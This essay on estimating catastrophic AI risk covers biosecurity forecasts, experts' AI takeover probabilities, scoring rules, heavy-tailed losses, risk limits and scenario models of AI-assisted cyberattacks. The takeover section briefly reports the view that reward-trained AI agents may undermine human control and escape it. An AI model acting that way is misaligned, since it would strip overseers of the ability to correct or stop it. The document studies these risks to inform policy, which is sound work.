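The clearest example of a forecast tied to a specific AI test comes from biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems with laboratory experiments.

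If the median expert's 0.3% estimate already allowed for the chance, q, that AI would pass, then q was at most 20%, because a higher q multiplied by the 1.5% risk given a pass would exceed 0.3%. If q was 10%, the risk without a pass would be about 0.17%.

AI had already met this condition. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a follow-up test in which OpenAI's o3 matched the top team as of April 2025, which the median respondent had not expected until after 2030. The institute thinks AI has probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats. If we take this literally, q is 1 and the yearly risk is 1.5%, or about 7% over five years if the yearly risk stays the same.

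There are reasons not to take it literally. A forecaster who thought a pass was years away may have expected it to come with many other signs of much more capable AI. If a model passes early without those other signs, the pass is less informative. Respondents could also decide that the test was a poorer guide to real laboratory work than they had assumed.

Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with novices provided evidence of that kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete the three core tasks, but only 5% did. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

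In the same survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and kept the weights private, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The trial provides no evidence that AI had met the influenza condition by mid-2025.

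*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar result with a different method, combining past cases with expert judgement. It estimates the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15%. That might rise to 1.0% if AI let an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them plan an attack. Both estimates put the risk at about five to seven times its earlier level once AI crosses the threshold, though an epidemic would still be unlikely in any one year.

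### Is AI catastrophe rare at all?

Some of the people closest to the technology do not think catastrophe is unlikely. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that AI really could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*). Hubinger considers the risk from current models low but worries about later systems that improve themselves, for which Anthropic does not yet have an alignment plan.

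Differences in definition don't explain this gap. Extinction would include the deaths of a tenth of humanity, so Hubinger's estimate implies that the chance of losing at least that many people by 2036 is also above 10%. The median expert on the panel put it at 2% by 2050. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, and a homeowner who faced that risk of fire would not consider it a remote extreme.

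In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), published the same week, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the risk of irreversible loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He thinks AI may soon automate AI research, which could produce superintelligent systems within months. Developers currently train AI agents to get as much reward as possible, and recent incidents suggest that this can lead agents to undermine human control. If superintelligent systems did this, he thinks humans would permanently lose control and most could die.

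By mid-November Christiano thought the risk of an AI takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, his figures imply a 30% chance of takeover once it exists:

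1/3 × 30% = 10%

This has the form of a threshold model, but the result isn't a tail event because the threshold is close and the danger beyond it is high. Someone who put the chance of superintelligence within a year at 3%, but otherwise agreed with Christiano, would get 0.9%. Someone who agreed with him about superintelligence, but put the chance of a takeover after it at 1%, would get 0.3%. Neither disagreement is about ξ, and data on past losses would do little to resolve either.

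In written comments, some forecasters on the expert panel argued for lower numbers because they expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt governments to impose protections before a tenth of humanity could die. Governments would need time to react, and both the optimists and the pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less of it. If a loss of control followed within months of automated research, there might be no useful warning.

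In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist and columnist Tim Harford questions the value of estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, commonly called P(doom). Good forecasting practice is to define an outcome, set a deadline and wait, but if the outcome is everyone's death, nobody will be left to check the forecast. Harford also suspects that people often make forecasts to get attention or start a conversation. Even an accurate number may not help with decisions. He describes a mainframe computer company that carefully forecast the demand for computing power but never asked whether customers would want it in mainframes or in laptops.

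Some people who give numbers make similar concessions. Christiano calls his numbers subjective beliefs, and they more than doubled in ten weeks. Harford quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes as an outsider and says he is too uncertain to argue for any particular position. He observes that in some circles a 30% chance of extinction within five years isn't considered extreme.

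Still, declining to give a number doesn't avoid the need to judge how large the risk is. A government that does nothing about a 10% risk in effect treats it as much smaller. Harford's criticism applies best to figures given without a date, definition or reasoning, and the surveys above include at least some of these.

### Why scoring can't tell 0.1% from 1%

Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe in the next five years and another gives 1%. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If five years pass without a catastrophe, the first forecaster scores 0.000001 and the second 0.0001. On an ordinary question where the event happens, forecasts of 60% and 70% score 0.16 and 0.09, a difference about 700 times as large. A forecaster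 can therefore reach the top of a ranking while being wrong by a factor of ten about every rare event.

The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, penalizes underestimates much more heavily. If the catastrophe occurs, a forecaster who gave it a 0.1% chance scores 6.9 and one who gave it 1% scores 4.6, where lower is better. If it doesn't occur, their scores differ by only 0.009, so the score barely distinguishes between them unless the catastrophe happens.

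No scoring rule can make up for the lack of evidence. Someone who initially trusted the 1% and 0.1% forecasters equally should, after five years without a catastrophe, put the chance that the 0.1% forecaster is right at 50.2%. By the rule of three, ruling out the 1% forecast at 95% confidence would take about 300 five-year periods without a catastrophe, or 1,500 years.

Forecasters can build a record faster by answering hundreds of unrelated questions about rare events. That record shows whether they tend to exaggerate small probabilities, but they might be good at judging floods and bankruptcies and bad at judging AI. The same caution applies to the AI forecasters. The institute reports that in July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on its ForecastBench test, which is good evidence of skill on questions whose answers soon become known. It is much weaker evidence of skill at estimating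 a probability as small as 0.47% or forecasting as far ahead as 2100.

Harford sees more promise in forecasts of smaller losses, which people can check. The institute's AI models already forecast several sizes of harm, and a forecaster who keeps misjudging small harms deserves less trust on large ones. But a good record on small losses is little evidence of accuracy on large ones if the large ones have a different cause, and the panel's odd exceedance curve suggests they would.

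Questions about the steps towards a catastrophe may be more useful. The biosecurity forecasters were wrong on two such questions, in opposite directions. They predicted that AI would match the virologists at least five years later than it did, and they expected about five times as many novices to succeed with AI's help in a trial as actually did. Superforecasters predicted the trial's results better than the specialists in biosecurity and virology.

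## How does the approach compare with calculating expected harm?

Expected harm and the tail approach usually lead to the same recommendations for frequent, limited losses. They differ when a few enormous losses could make up most of the total, because expected harm then depends on the part of the exceedance curve that analysts know least about. Defenders of expected harm reply that it still gives the right answer, even for irreversible losses, if the measure of loss is right.

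### One number for every risk

If an AI system has a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing 50 deaths and a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing 20,000, its expected harm is 0.5 + 2, or 2.5 deaths a year. Expected harms can be added even when the risks are related, so a government can total the figures for cyberattacks, accidents and biological weapons without knowing how one affects another. It can then compare the total with benefits in the same unit, such as lives that AI saves in medicine.

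Measuring dangers in a common unit also shows where safety spending does the most good. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Because companies set capability thresholds separately for each danger, the thresholds may allow much more risk from one danger than from another.

Some regulators already limit expected harm. American rules for rocket launches once had separate limits on expected casualties from debris, toxic gas and blast, each of 30 in a million. Regulators later replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined.

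### What a heavy tail does to the average

Imagine a kind of disaster that always kills at least 1,000 people and can't kill more than 8 billion. Between those limits, deaths follow a power law. If L is the minimum, H is the maximum and a is 1/ξ, the average number of deaths per event is

a/(1 − a) × (L^a × H^(1−a) − L) / (1 − (L/H)^a)

except when ξ is 1, where it is L × log(H/L) / (1 − L/H).

| ξ | Median event | Average event | Share of the average from events above 1 million deaths | Average event if the maximum were 800 million |
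|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 1,600 | 3,000 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 16,000 | 57% | 14,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 2.8 million | 99% | 890,000 |

The typical event hardly changes from row to row, but the average grows almost a thousandfold. The average therefore depends heavily on ξ, which is very hard to estimate from a few cases. Even if analysts knew the curve was a pure power law, a best estimate of ξ = 1 from 20 recorded events would have a 95% interval of about 0.56 to 1.44. The average could then be anywhere from 2,300 to 290,000 deaths.

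The value of ξ can reverse a decision. Suppose these disasters happen once a century on average, and a safety measure costing $1 billion a year would halve their rate. The measure would cost about $67 million per life saved if ξ is 0.67, $13 million if it is 1, and $71,000 if it is 2. A government that values a life at $10 million would reject the measure in the first case, face a close call in the second, and adopt it in the third.

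### The dismal theorem

A heavy tail can also come from ignorance. The economist Martin Weitzman showed this for climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), where future growth depends on a quantity whose spread nobody knows exactly. If analysts knew the spread, they could use a normal curve, which has a light tail. With finitely many observations, they must instead average over many normal curves, some of them very wide. The result is a Student-t curve, which looks almost normal in the middle but has a power-law tail. The tail gets thinner with more observations but stays heavy for any finite number of them.

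Weitzman also assumes that extra consumption is worth more to people who have less. With the degree of risk aversion he uses, a society with a tenth of today's consumption values an extra unit 100 times as much as we do, and one with a hundredth values it 10,000 times as much. The table combines these values with invented probabilities, which follow a power law in the logarithm of consumption.

| Future consumption, compared with today's | Chance of falling that low | Value of an extra unit (today = 1) | Chance × value |
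|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1 in 16,000 | 10,000 | 0.6 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 81,000 | 1 million | 12 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 256,000 | 100 million | 390 |

The value rises faster than the chance falls, so each row adds more to the total than the one above it, and the total has no limit. Taken literally, this result means that society should give up an unlimited amount today for one guaranteed extra unit of consumption in two centuries. Weitzman called it the dismal theorem. With a normal curve, the chance in the second row would be 1 in 3 billion and the product about 0.000003, so an analyst could safely ignore the rows below it.

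The theorem needs three assumptions:

- analysts have no prior knowledge that rules out a very large spread;
- the value of extra consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero;
- nothing limits the total damage.

Weitzman drops the last one by asking how much a society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction. If it values its survival at 100 times its yearly consumption, the lowest consumption level that counts is about 1% of today's, and at 1,000 times it is about 0.1%. In the table, moving from 100 to 1,000 raises the contribution of the worst outcomes twentyfold, from 0.6 to 12, and nobody knows the value of survival to within a factor of ten.

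### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the dismal theorem's conditions are too narrow to undermine ordinary cost-benefit analysis because they exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. He developed the case in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). If ruin were infinitely bad, he wrote, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of an impact. In practice, societies accept tiny risks of ruin when prevention costs too much. He also used ice-core records to argue that a doubling of carbon dioxide can't warm the planet by more than about 12 °C, a limit that is enough to keep the expected harm finite.

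Nordhaus then examined ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries since 1950. The exponent of the exceedance curve, 1/ξ, was about 4.2 for all large falls and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. He concluded that the tail was too thin for the theorem to apply. The margin is smaller than he suggests, because he puts the exceedance exponent into a formula meant for the exponent of the probability density. With Weitzman's degree of risk aversion, the theorem applies if the exceedance exponent is 2 or less, and the estimate of 2.4 has a standard error of at least 0.75.

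Nordhaus's strongest point is that the theorem contains no policy. A decision depends on how much a policy changes the expected loss. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, they are irrelevant to the choice, however terrible they would be. For cases where policy does matter, Nordhaus suggests a practical test. A city deciding how far to keep buildings from a fault line could plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000 and then in 10,000. If the best distance levels off as the period gets longer, the city can choose that distance, but if it keeps growing, there is no best distance.

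Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered that replacing infinity with a large finite number doesn't solve the real problem, because the result still depends on where the analyst sets the limit. He wanted economists to keep using cost-benefit analysis, but to try many assumptions about extreme outcomes and tell policymakers when the answer changes.

Much of this applies to AI. Analysts have less data on AI losses than climate scientists have on temperature, and a loss of control over AI could damage everything people value at once. Nordhaus's physical limit has no equivalent, because there is no record comparable to ice cores that shows how much harm AI could do. The number of people alive limits the death toll, but the maximum loss is far higher if it includes the future generations that extinction would prevent. Nordhaus's point about policy applies directly. A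 company considering delaying a model should count only the risk that the delay would remove, which may be small if a rival is about to release a similar one.

### Measures that keep the shape of the tail

Banks and insurers describe the tail separately from the average. The 99% value at risk is the level that only 1% of losses exceed. The 99% expected shortfall is the average loss in that worst 1%. The values for the invented disaster, in deaths per event, are as follows.

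| ξ | Average | 99% value at risk | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 3,000 | 22,000 | 65,000 |
| 1 | 16,000 | 100,000 | 1.1 million |
| 2 | 2.8 million | 9.3 million | 270 million |

Value at risk is easier to estimate because it needs only the point where the worst 1% of outcomes begins, but it ignores how large the losses beyond that point are. An AI product with a 0.9% yearly chance of losing $1 billion has a 99% value at risk of zero. Two independent products of this kind have a 1.8% chance of at least one loss, so their combined value at risk jumps to $1 billion. Expected shortfall avoids this jump, at $900 million for each product and about $1 billion for the pair. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, has replaced value at risk with expected shortfall in its rules on trading losses. But because expected shortfall is an average, it is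 infinite when ξ is 1 or more and there is no maximum loss.

Safety regulators often use a frequency–severity limit instead, which sets a maximum yearly rate for each size of accident. On a chart it is a line that the exceedance curve must stay below. Koessler and colleagues cite limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people:

| Activity | Unacceptable yearly rate | Acceptable yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
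| Transport of dangerous substances, UK | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Fixed installations and tunnels, Switzerland | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

Between the two rates, regulators commonly require operators to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

The slope of the line reflects how much worse a society considers one large accident than many small ones. The Dutch guideline for chemical plants allows an accident with 10 deaths once in 100,000 years, but one with 100 deaths only once in 10 million years. An accident with ten times the deaths must therefore be a hundred times rarer, whereas keeping expected harm equal would require it to be only ten times rarer.

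By these standards, experts' estimates of AI risk are very high. The median forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel imply a yearly chance of 0.06% to 0.09% that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity. That is six to nine times the rate the UK treats as unacceptable for a transport accident with 1,000 deaths, although the AI catastrophe would kill at least 800,000 times as many people. The comparison is rough because the British limit covers one activity in one country, while the forecasts cover all AI worldwide.

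### Should AI have limits like these?

No major jurisdiction has set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a public process to agree on them. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers meanwhile commit to their own limits, such as "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The same paper proposes eventually expressing the limit as probability multiplied by severity. That product is expected harm, which doesn't show how quickly probability falls as harm increases. The infrastructure example is better in this respect because it fixes one point on a frequency–severity line, and a regulator could add stricter limits for larger damage.

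*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers should model their systems' risks, independent experts should audit the risk models, and regulators should compare the results with limits set in advance. In all five industries the paper reviews, including nuclear power and finance, regulation combines probabilities with firm guarantees against certain events. AI developers can't yet offer such guarantees because they don't fully understand how their systems work.

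Current practice is far from this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 7% on setting a risk tolerance because the framework only implied one through its capability thresholds. More generally, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that new AI safety practices often don't match established risk management.

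Risk estimates are unreliable, and *Bounding the Black Box* points out that AI also has no accident record from which to derive numerical limits. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that methods from other industries may need adapting. A chemical spill leads directly to illness, whereas AI risk may depend on a capability several steps away from any harm.

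Critics also compare AI to electricity, whose suppliers can't foresee or answer for every use. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can specify which harms count, as courts do when they decide how far responsibility extends.

Deciding what each limit covers and who sets it raises further problems. If ten companies are each allowed to create a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the total can reach about 1 in 1,000. Limiting only the risk that a company adds to what its rivals already create could encourage all of them to be reckless, since each could argue that the others will be. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that AI companies choose the thresholds without basing them on a level of risk that society has accepted, which gives only an appearance of safety.

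### Losses that nobody can undo

An average is a good guide to losses that repeat. An insurer with thousands of claims a year will pay out close to the expected total, and it can raise its prices after a bad year. An irreversible catastrophe may leave no later years in which to make up the loss.

Suppose a society can choose a safe technology that makes it 2% richer each year, or a risky one that makes it 5% richer but has a 1% yearly chance of destroying everything. After a century, the safe choice leaves it 7 times as rich. The risky choice gives an expected wealth of 48 times today's, which is the average of a 37% chance of being about 130 times as rich and a 63% chance of having nothing. A society that kept maximizing expected wealth would have about a 1-in-23,000 chance of surviving for a thousand years.

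Defenders of expected value reply that wealth is the wrong thing to average, because going from 7 times today's wealth to 130 times matters much less than going from 7 times to nothing. On Weitzman's measure, which reflects this difference, the safe choice scores 99.9 and the risky one 37, given his degree of risk aversion, a minimum at 1% of today's consumption and a score of zero for destruction. Expected value then favours the safe choice without a special rule for irreversible losses. A rule against any chance of ruin would also be unworkable, for the reason Nordhaus gave with his asteroid example.

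The chance to learn is another reason for caution. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a planner who cares only about expected output minus damage and has no extra aversion to risk. A new technology raises growth but may turn out to be harmful, and some industries that have adopted it won't be able to go back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. The planner moves an industry to the new technology once the yearly gain exceeds

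(chance of disaster that year) × (chance the industry can't go back) × (lasting loss if it can't)

In their example, the initial chance that the technology is disastrous is 20%, and if it is, the disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without one, the chance that the technology is disastrous has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Half the industries that adopt the technology can't later abandon it, and the damage is one to five times an industry's output. Under these assumptions, the best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

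Faster growth means slower adoption because the damage grows along with the technology. At a 4% annual discount rate, a permanent loss that starts at $1 a year is worth $71 today if it grows by 2.6% a year and $500 if it grows by 3.8%. The long delay therefore depends partly on a growth rate very close to the discount rate, much as the average of a heavy-tailed loss depends on the cap. When damages are small, faster growth instead favours faster adoption.

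Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private companies adopt the technology too early if they bear only part of the damage. Their remedies include taxes on use and a temporary ban in the most dangerous industries. Both remedies require some idea of the damage in each industry, and Carpenter and colleagues question how anyone would estimate it in advance.

The model assumes that society learns at the same speed however little it uses the technology. If people learn mainly through use, they learn less by waiting. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* therefore favours small-scale experiments over a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit them. That works best for models that a developer can still withdraw. Weitzman made the same point about climate change, where waiting to see what happens is risky because about 35% of added carbon dioxide is still in the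 air a century later.

### When the two approaches agree

Both approaches favour any option whose exceedance curve is lower at every size of loss. A safeguard that makes both small and large losses rarer only has to be worth its cost. The two approaches also mostly agree about frequent, limited losses, such as wrong refunds from a chatbot, where a company can measure the average and survive the worst year.

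The two approaches can disagree when the options' risk curves cross. Suppose 1,000 hospitals could use separate AI systems that each fail on one day in 1,000, or share a better model that fails everywhere at once on one day in 2,000. Sharing cuts the average number of hospital failures from 1 a day to 0.5, so it is the better option by expected failures. But a rule that 100 or more hospitals may fail together at most once a century would exclude it, because all 1,000 would fail together about every five and a half years.

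A better measure of loss could settle the disagreement in this case. If patients die mainly when no nearby hospital can take them, expected deaths may also favour separate systems. It is harder to decide, for example, whether to release a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, because expected harm could support either answer, depending on the assumed ξ and the maximum loss. A frequency–severity limit avoids the average, but the regulator still has to estimate the catastrophe's probability, and the limit does not account for the benefits of release.

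## How does the approach compare with building scenarios?

The scenario method starts from causes, and writing out the steps to a disaster shows where someone could interrupt it. The tail approach starts from the sizes of losses, so it shows how often losses of each size occur but not why. An analyst can use both, because a list of scenarios with their rates and losses gives an exceedance curve. Neither method is much help with a disaster that nobody has imagined and that resembles nothing on record.

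The method comes from nuclear engineering, as Jackson and colleagues explain in their paper on open problems in AI risk modelling. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. A fault tree starts from the disaster, such as a damaged reactor core, and works back to the failures that could combine to cause it. An event tree starts from one failure, such as a loss of coolant, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. Both require engineers to know in advance how a plant can fail, which is much harder for a general-purpose AI system because people use it in ways its developer never planned.

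### Six steps from a story to a number

SaferAI, an organisation that develops methods for managing AI risk, has adapted this tradition to AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. Each combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Cyberattacks alone gave 560 combinations, so the analysts keep the ones that are plausible, common in past records and likely to change with AI's help.
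2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The chance of success splits further into steps that must all succeed.
3. Estimate every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. This is the baseline.
4. Choose a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for each factor and rank its tasks by difficulty.
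5. Ask experts what each factor would become if attackers had an AI system that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. The experts answer alone, discuss their reasons and answer again.
6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges, multiply them together, and repeat many times to get a distribution of yearly harm.

The table gives an invented example of ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. An attack has three steps, with success rates of 50%, 40% and 20% in the baseline, and 60%, 50% and 30% with AI.

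| Factor | Baseline | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 4% | 9% | 2.25 |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.5 million | 1.25 |
| Expected yearly harm | $80 million | $405 million | 5.1 |

Expected harm rises fivefold, although no single factor much more than doubles. The model also helps defenders choose what to do. If better security cut the probability of the last step from 30% to 10%, expected harm would fall by two-thirds, to $135 million. Someone who only had a record of past ransomware losses couldn't estimate that reduction.

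Once experts have linked the benchmark tasks in steps 4 and 5 to factors, a developer can get a risk estimate from a new model's score without asking the experts again. Unlike a capability threshold, this link gives a different estimate for each level of ability.

Much depends on the experts, so Murray and colleagues tested whether one of them would notice false estimates. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a baseline model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent the model to a cybersecurity specialist to review. The specialist objected to all three. This is encouraging, but there was only one reviewer, and slightly wrong probabilities are harder to catch than falsified ones.

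### What the cyber study found

A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the six steps to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It compared the baseline with two levels of AI capability. The first matched the best models of October 2025, which solved about 55% of the tasks on one benchmark and 12.5% on another. The second was a hypothetical model that could reliably solve every task on both benchmarks.

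The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Even a single scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, required 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds. The researchers therefore used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. They gave five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 different invented careers in cybersecurity, and a human specialist checked the simulated answers for implausible values.

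With the AI of 2025, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and the increase was largest for amateur phishing. Expected harm was higher still with the hypothetical model. No single factor explained the increase across scenarios, and the number of attempts was never the main factor. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. Murray and colleagues published the numbers so that other experts could say exactly where they disagree, and they advise against using them for decisions yet.

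Expected harm fell in the two remaining scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But expected harm also fell partly because the experts' ranges were often narrower and more symmetric than those in the baseline. Such ranges put less weight on the tail, which lowers the average even when the most likely value rises.

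The study's formula for the average of an uncertain quantity shows how this happens:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline damage per attack is most likely $1 million but could be anything from almost nothing to $50 million, with an average of $9 million. A simulated expert raises the most likely value to $1.5 million but gives a range of only $0.5 million to $4 million. The average drops to $1.75 million, so AI appears to cut the damage by 80% even though the expert believed it would make a typical attack worse.

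On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded when the estimates were multiplied together, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times higher. The humans' distribution also had a heavier upper tail, which became heavier as the AI became more capable, while the simulated experts' distribution showed no such pattern. If the simulated experts behaved the same way in the other eight scenarios, the study understates the worst outcomes there.

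The human experts' estimates also had faults. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline, and another expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI.

A deeper problem for both groups is that the experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about the *average* loss, not how much losses vary from one attack to the next. If an attack costs nothing 999 times in 1,000 and $1 billion the other time, an expert who knew this would give an average of $1 million with no uncertainty, and the simulation would never produce a $1 billion loss. The distributions in the simulation also have upper limits, so their ξ is negative whatever the experts believe about extreme events. In both papers, Murray and colleagues recommend modelling the tail separately. In the cyber study, they add that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given loss, which an exceedance curve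 would show, to an expected loss.

### Networks and checklists

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the whole model as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each point is an uncertain event or quantity and arrows show which points affect which others. Each point has a table of probabilities that depend on the points leading into it. When new evidence arrives about any point, a computer can update the probabilities for all the others.

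Suppose there is a 30% chance that a criminal group has a capable AI model. Its phishing campaigns succeed 10% of the time with the model and 2% without it, so the chance that the next campaign succeeds is 4.4%. If it succeeds, the chance that the group has the model rises to 68%, and the chance that the following campaign succeeds rises to 7.5%.

The network also models how a shared cause affects the worst case. If the campaigns were independent and each had a 4.4% chance of success, ten successes in a row would be about 1,100 times less likely than in the network.

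SaferAI also calculates its results with a Bayesian network, but a simple one that runs from benchmark scores to harm. It can't be used to infer, for instance, what success at one step implies about success at another. Jackson, Raman and colleagues want a network that combines benchmark scores, attack reports and other evidence, so that a company or regulator can see a risk threshold approaching. They reviewed the cyber thresholds in companies' safety policies and found that most are only weakly linked to evidence. Their case study is phishing, which they break down into more convincing messages, better-chosen victims, automated infrastructure, more attacks, and defenders' use of AI.

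This flexibility requires someone to supply many probabilities. A point with five yes-or-no causes needs 32, and one with ten needs 1,024. The workshop paper lists this and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts among the method's main limits.

A third design, from *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025), tries to cover more dangers by starting with the AI system itself instead of a set of attacks. Assessors review its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what it has the means to do, and the areas of life it could affect. They look for harm from each of these alone and in combination, and from incompetence as well as skill. They then trace paths forward from the system to possible harms and backward from harms to the system. This makes assessors less likely to overlook a danger just because it doesn't resemble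 a familiar attack, but Murray and colleagues warn that the number of scenarios could be overwhelming.

To keep the work manageable, assessors place each risk in a broad band instead of giving an exact probability. They multiply three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that the misuse causes harm. Using bands avoids claiming a precision that nobody can defend. But if the band for each probability spans a factor of ten, the band for their product spans a factor of 1,000, which might include both risks that a regulator would accept and risks that it would forbid.

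### Stories for underwriters

As part of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, the US government sent insurers a hypothetical attack and required them to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. In the scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta on a Tuesday morning in September 2023. The government specified the street corner, the wind and the neighbourhoods affected.

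Carpenter and colleagues want to do the same for AI, in a process they call dark speculation. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, whose job is to assess risks for insurers, estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The organisers combine these figures with estimates from real events, publish the result and start again with a new story. Carpenter proposed a federal exercise in August 2026. It would be harder than the Atlanta exercise, where insurers had to estimate the loss but not its probability.

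Building scenarios is meant to shrink the set of catastrophes that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues divide all possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Each new scenario moves one from the third group to the second. Without scenarios, people tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

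They also give a formula for what an analyst misses by not taking part. Let λₖ be the yearly rate of imagined catastrophe *k*, mₖ its average loss, and πₖ the chance that the analyst would have taken it into account anyway. The error in the analyst's estimate of expected yearly harm is

(π₁ − 1)λ₁m₁ + (π₂ − 1)λ₂m₂ + …

with one term for each imagined catastrophe. Every π is at most 1, so the error is negative or zero, meaning that the analyst underestimates the harm. Suppose the stories include a cyberattack with a rate of 1% a year and a loss of $20 billion, and a financial crisis with a rate of 0.1% and a loss of $1 trillion. An analyst with an even chance of considering the first, and no chance of considering the second, would underestimate expected harm by $0.1 billion + $1 billion, or $1.1 billion a year.

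However, the formula compares the analyst's estimate with the underwriters' estimate rather than with the true expected harm. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates but assume that they average out to zero. If the underwriters instead set the rate of the financial crisis ten times too high, the true expected harm from both events is $0.3 billion a year. The exercise gives $1.2 billion, $0.9 billion too high, while the analyst who ignored the crisis is only $0.2 billion too low. Nobody could detect the error from past data, because the crisis has never happened. The model also assumes that the average loss is finite, which excludes any catastrophe with a ξ of 1 or more.

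Carpenter and colleagues recognise that frightening stories could inflate estimates, so they keep the writers and underwriters apart. Someone who didn't invent a story may find it easier to doubt. But in their model the separation helps partly because they assume that underwriters' errors about the rate get smaller as the imagined disaster gets larger. The opposite seems at least as likely, because the largest disasters are the least like anything that underwriters have priced before.

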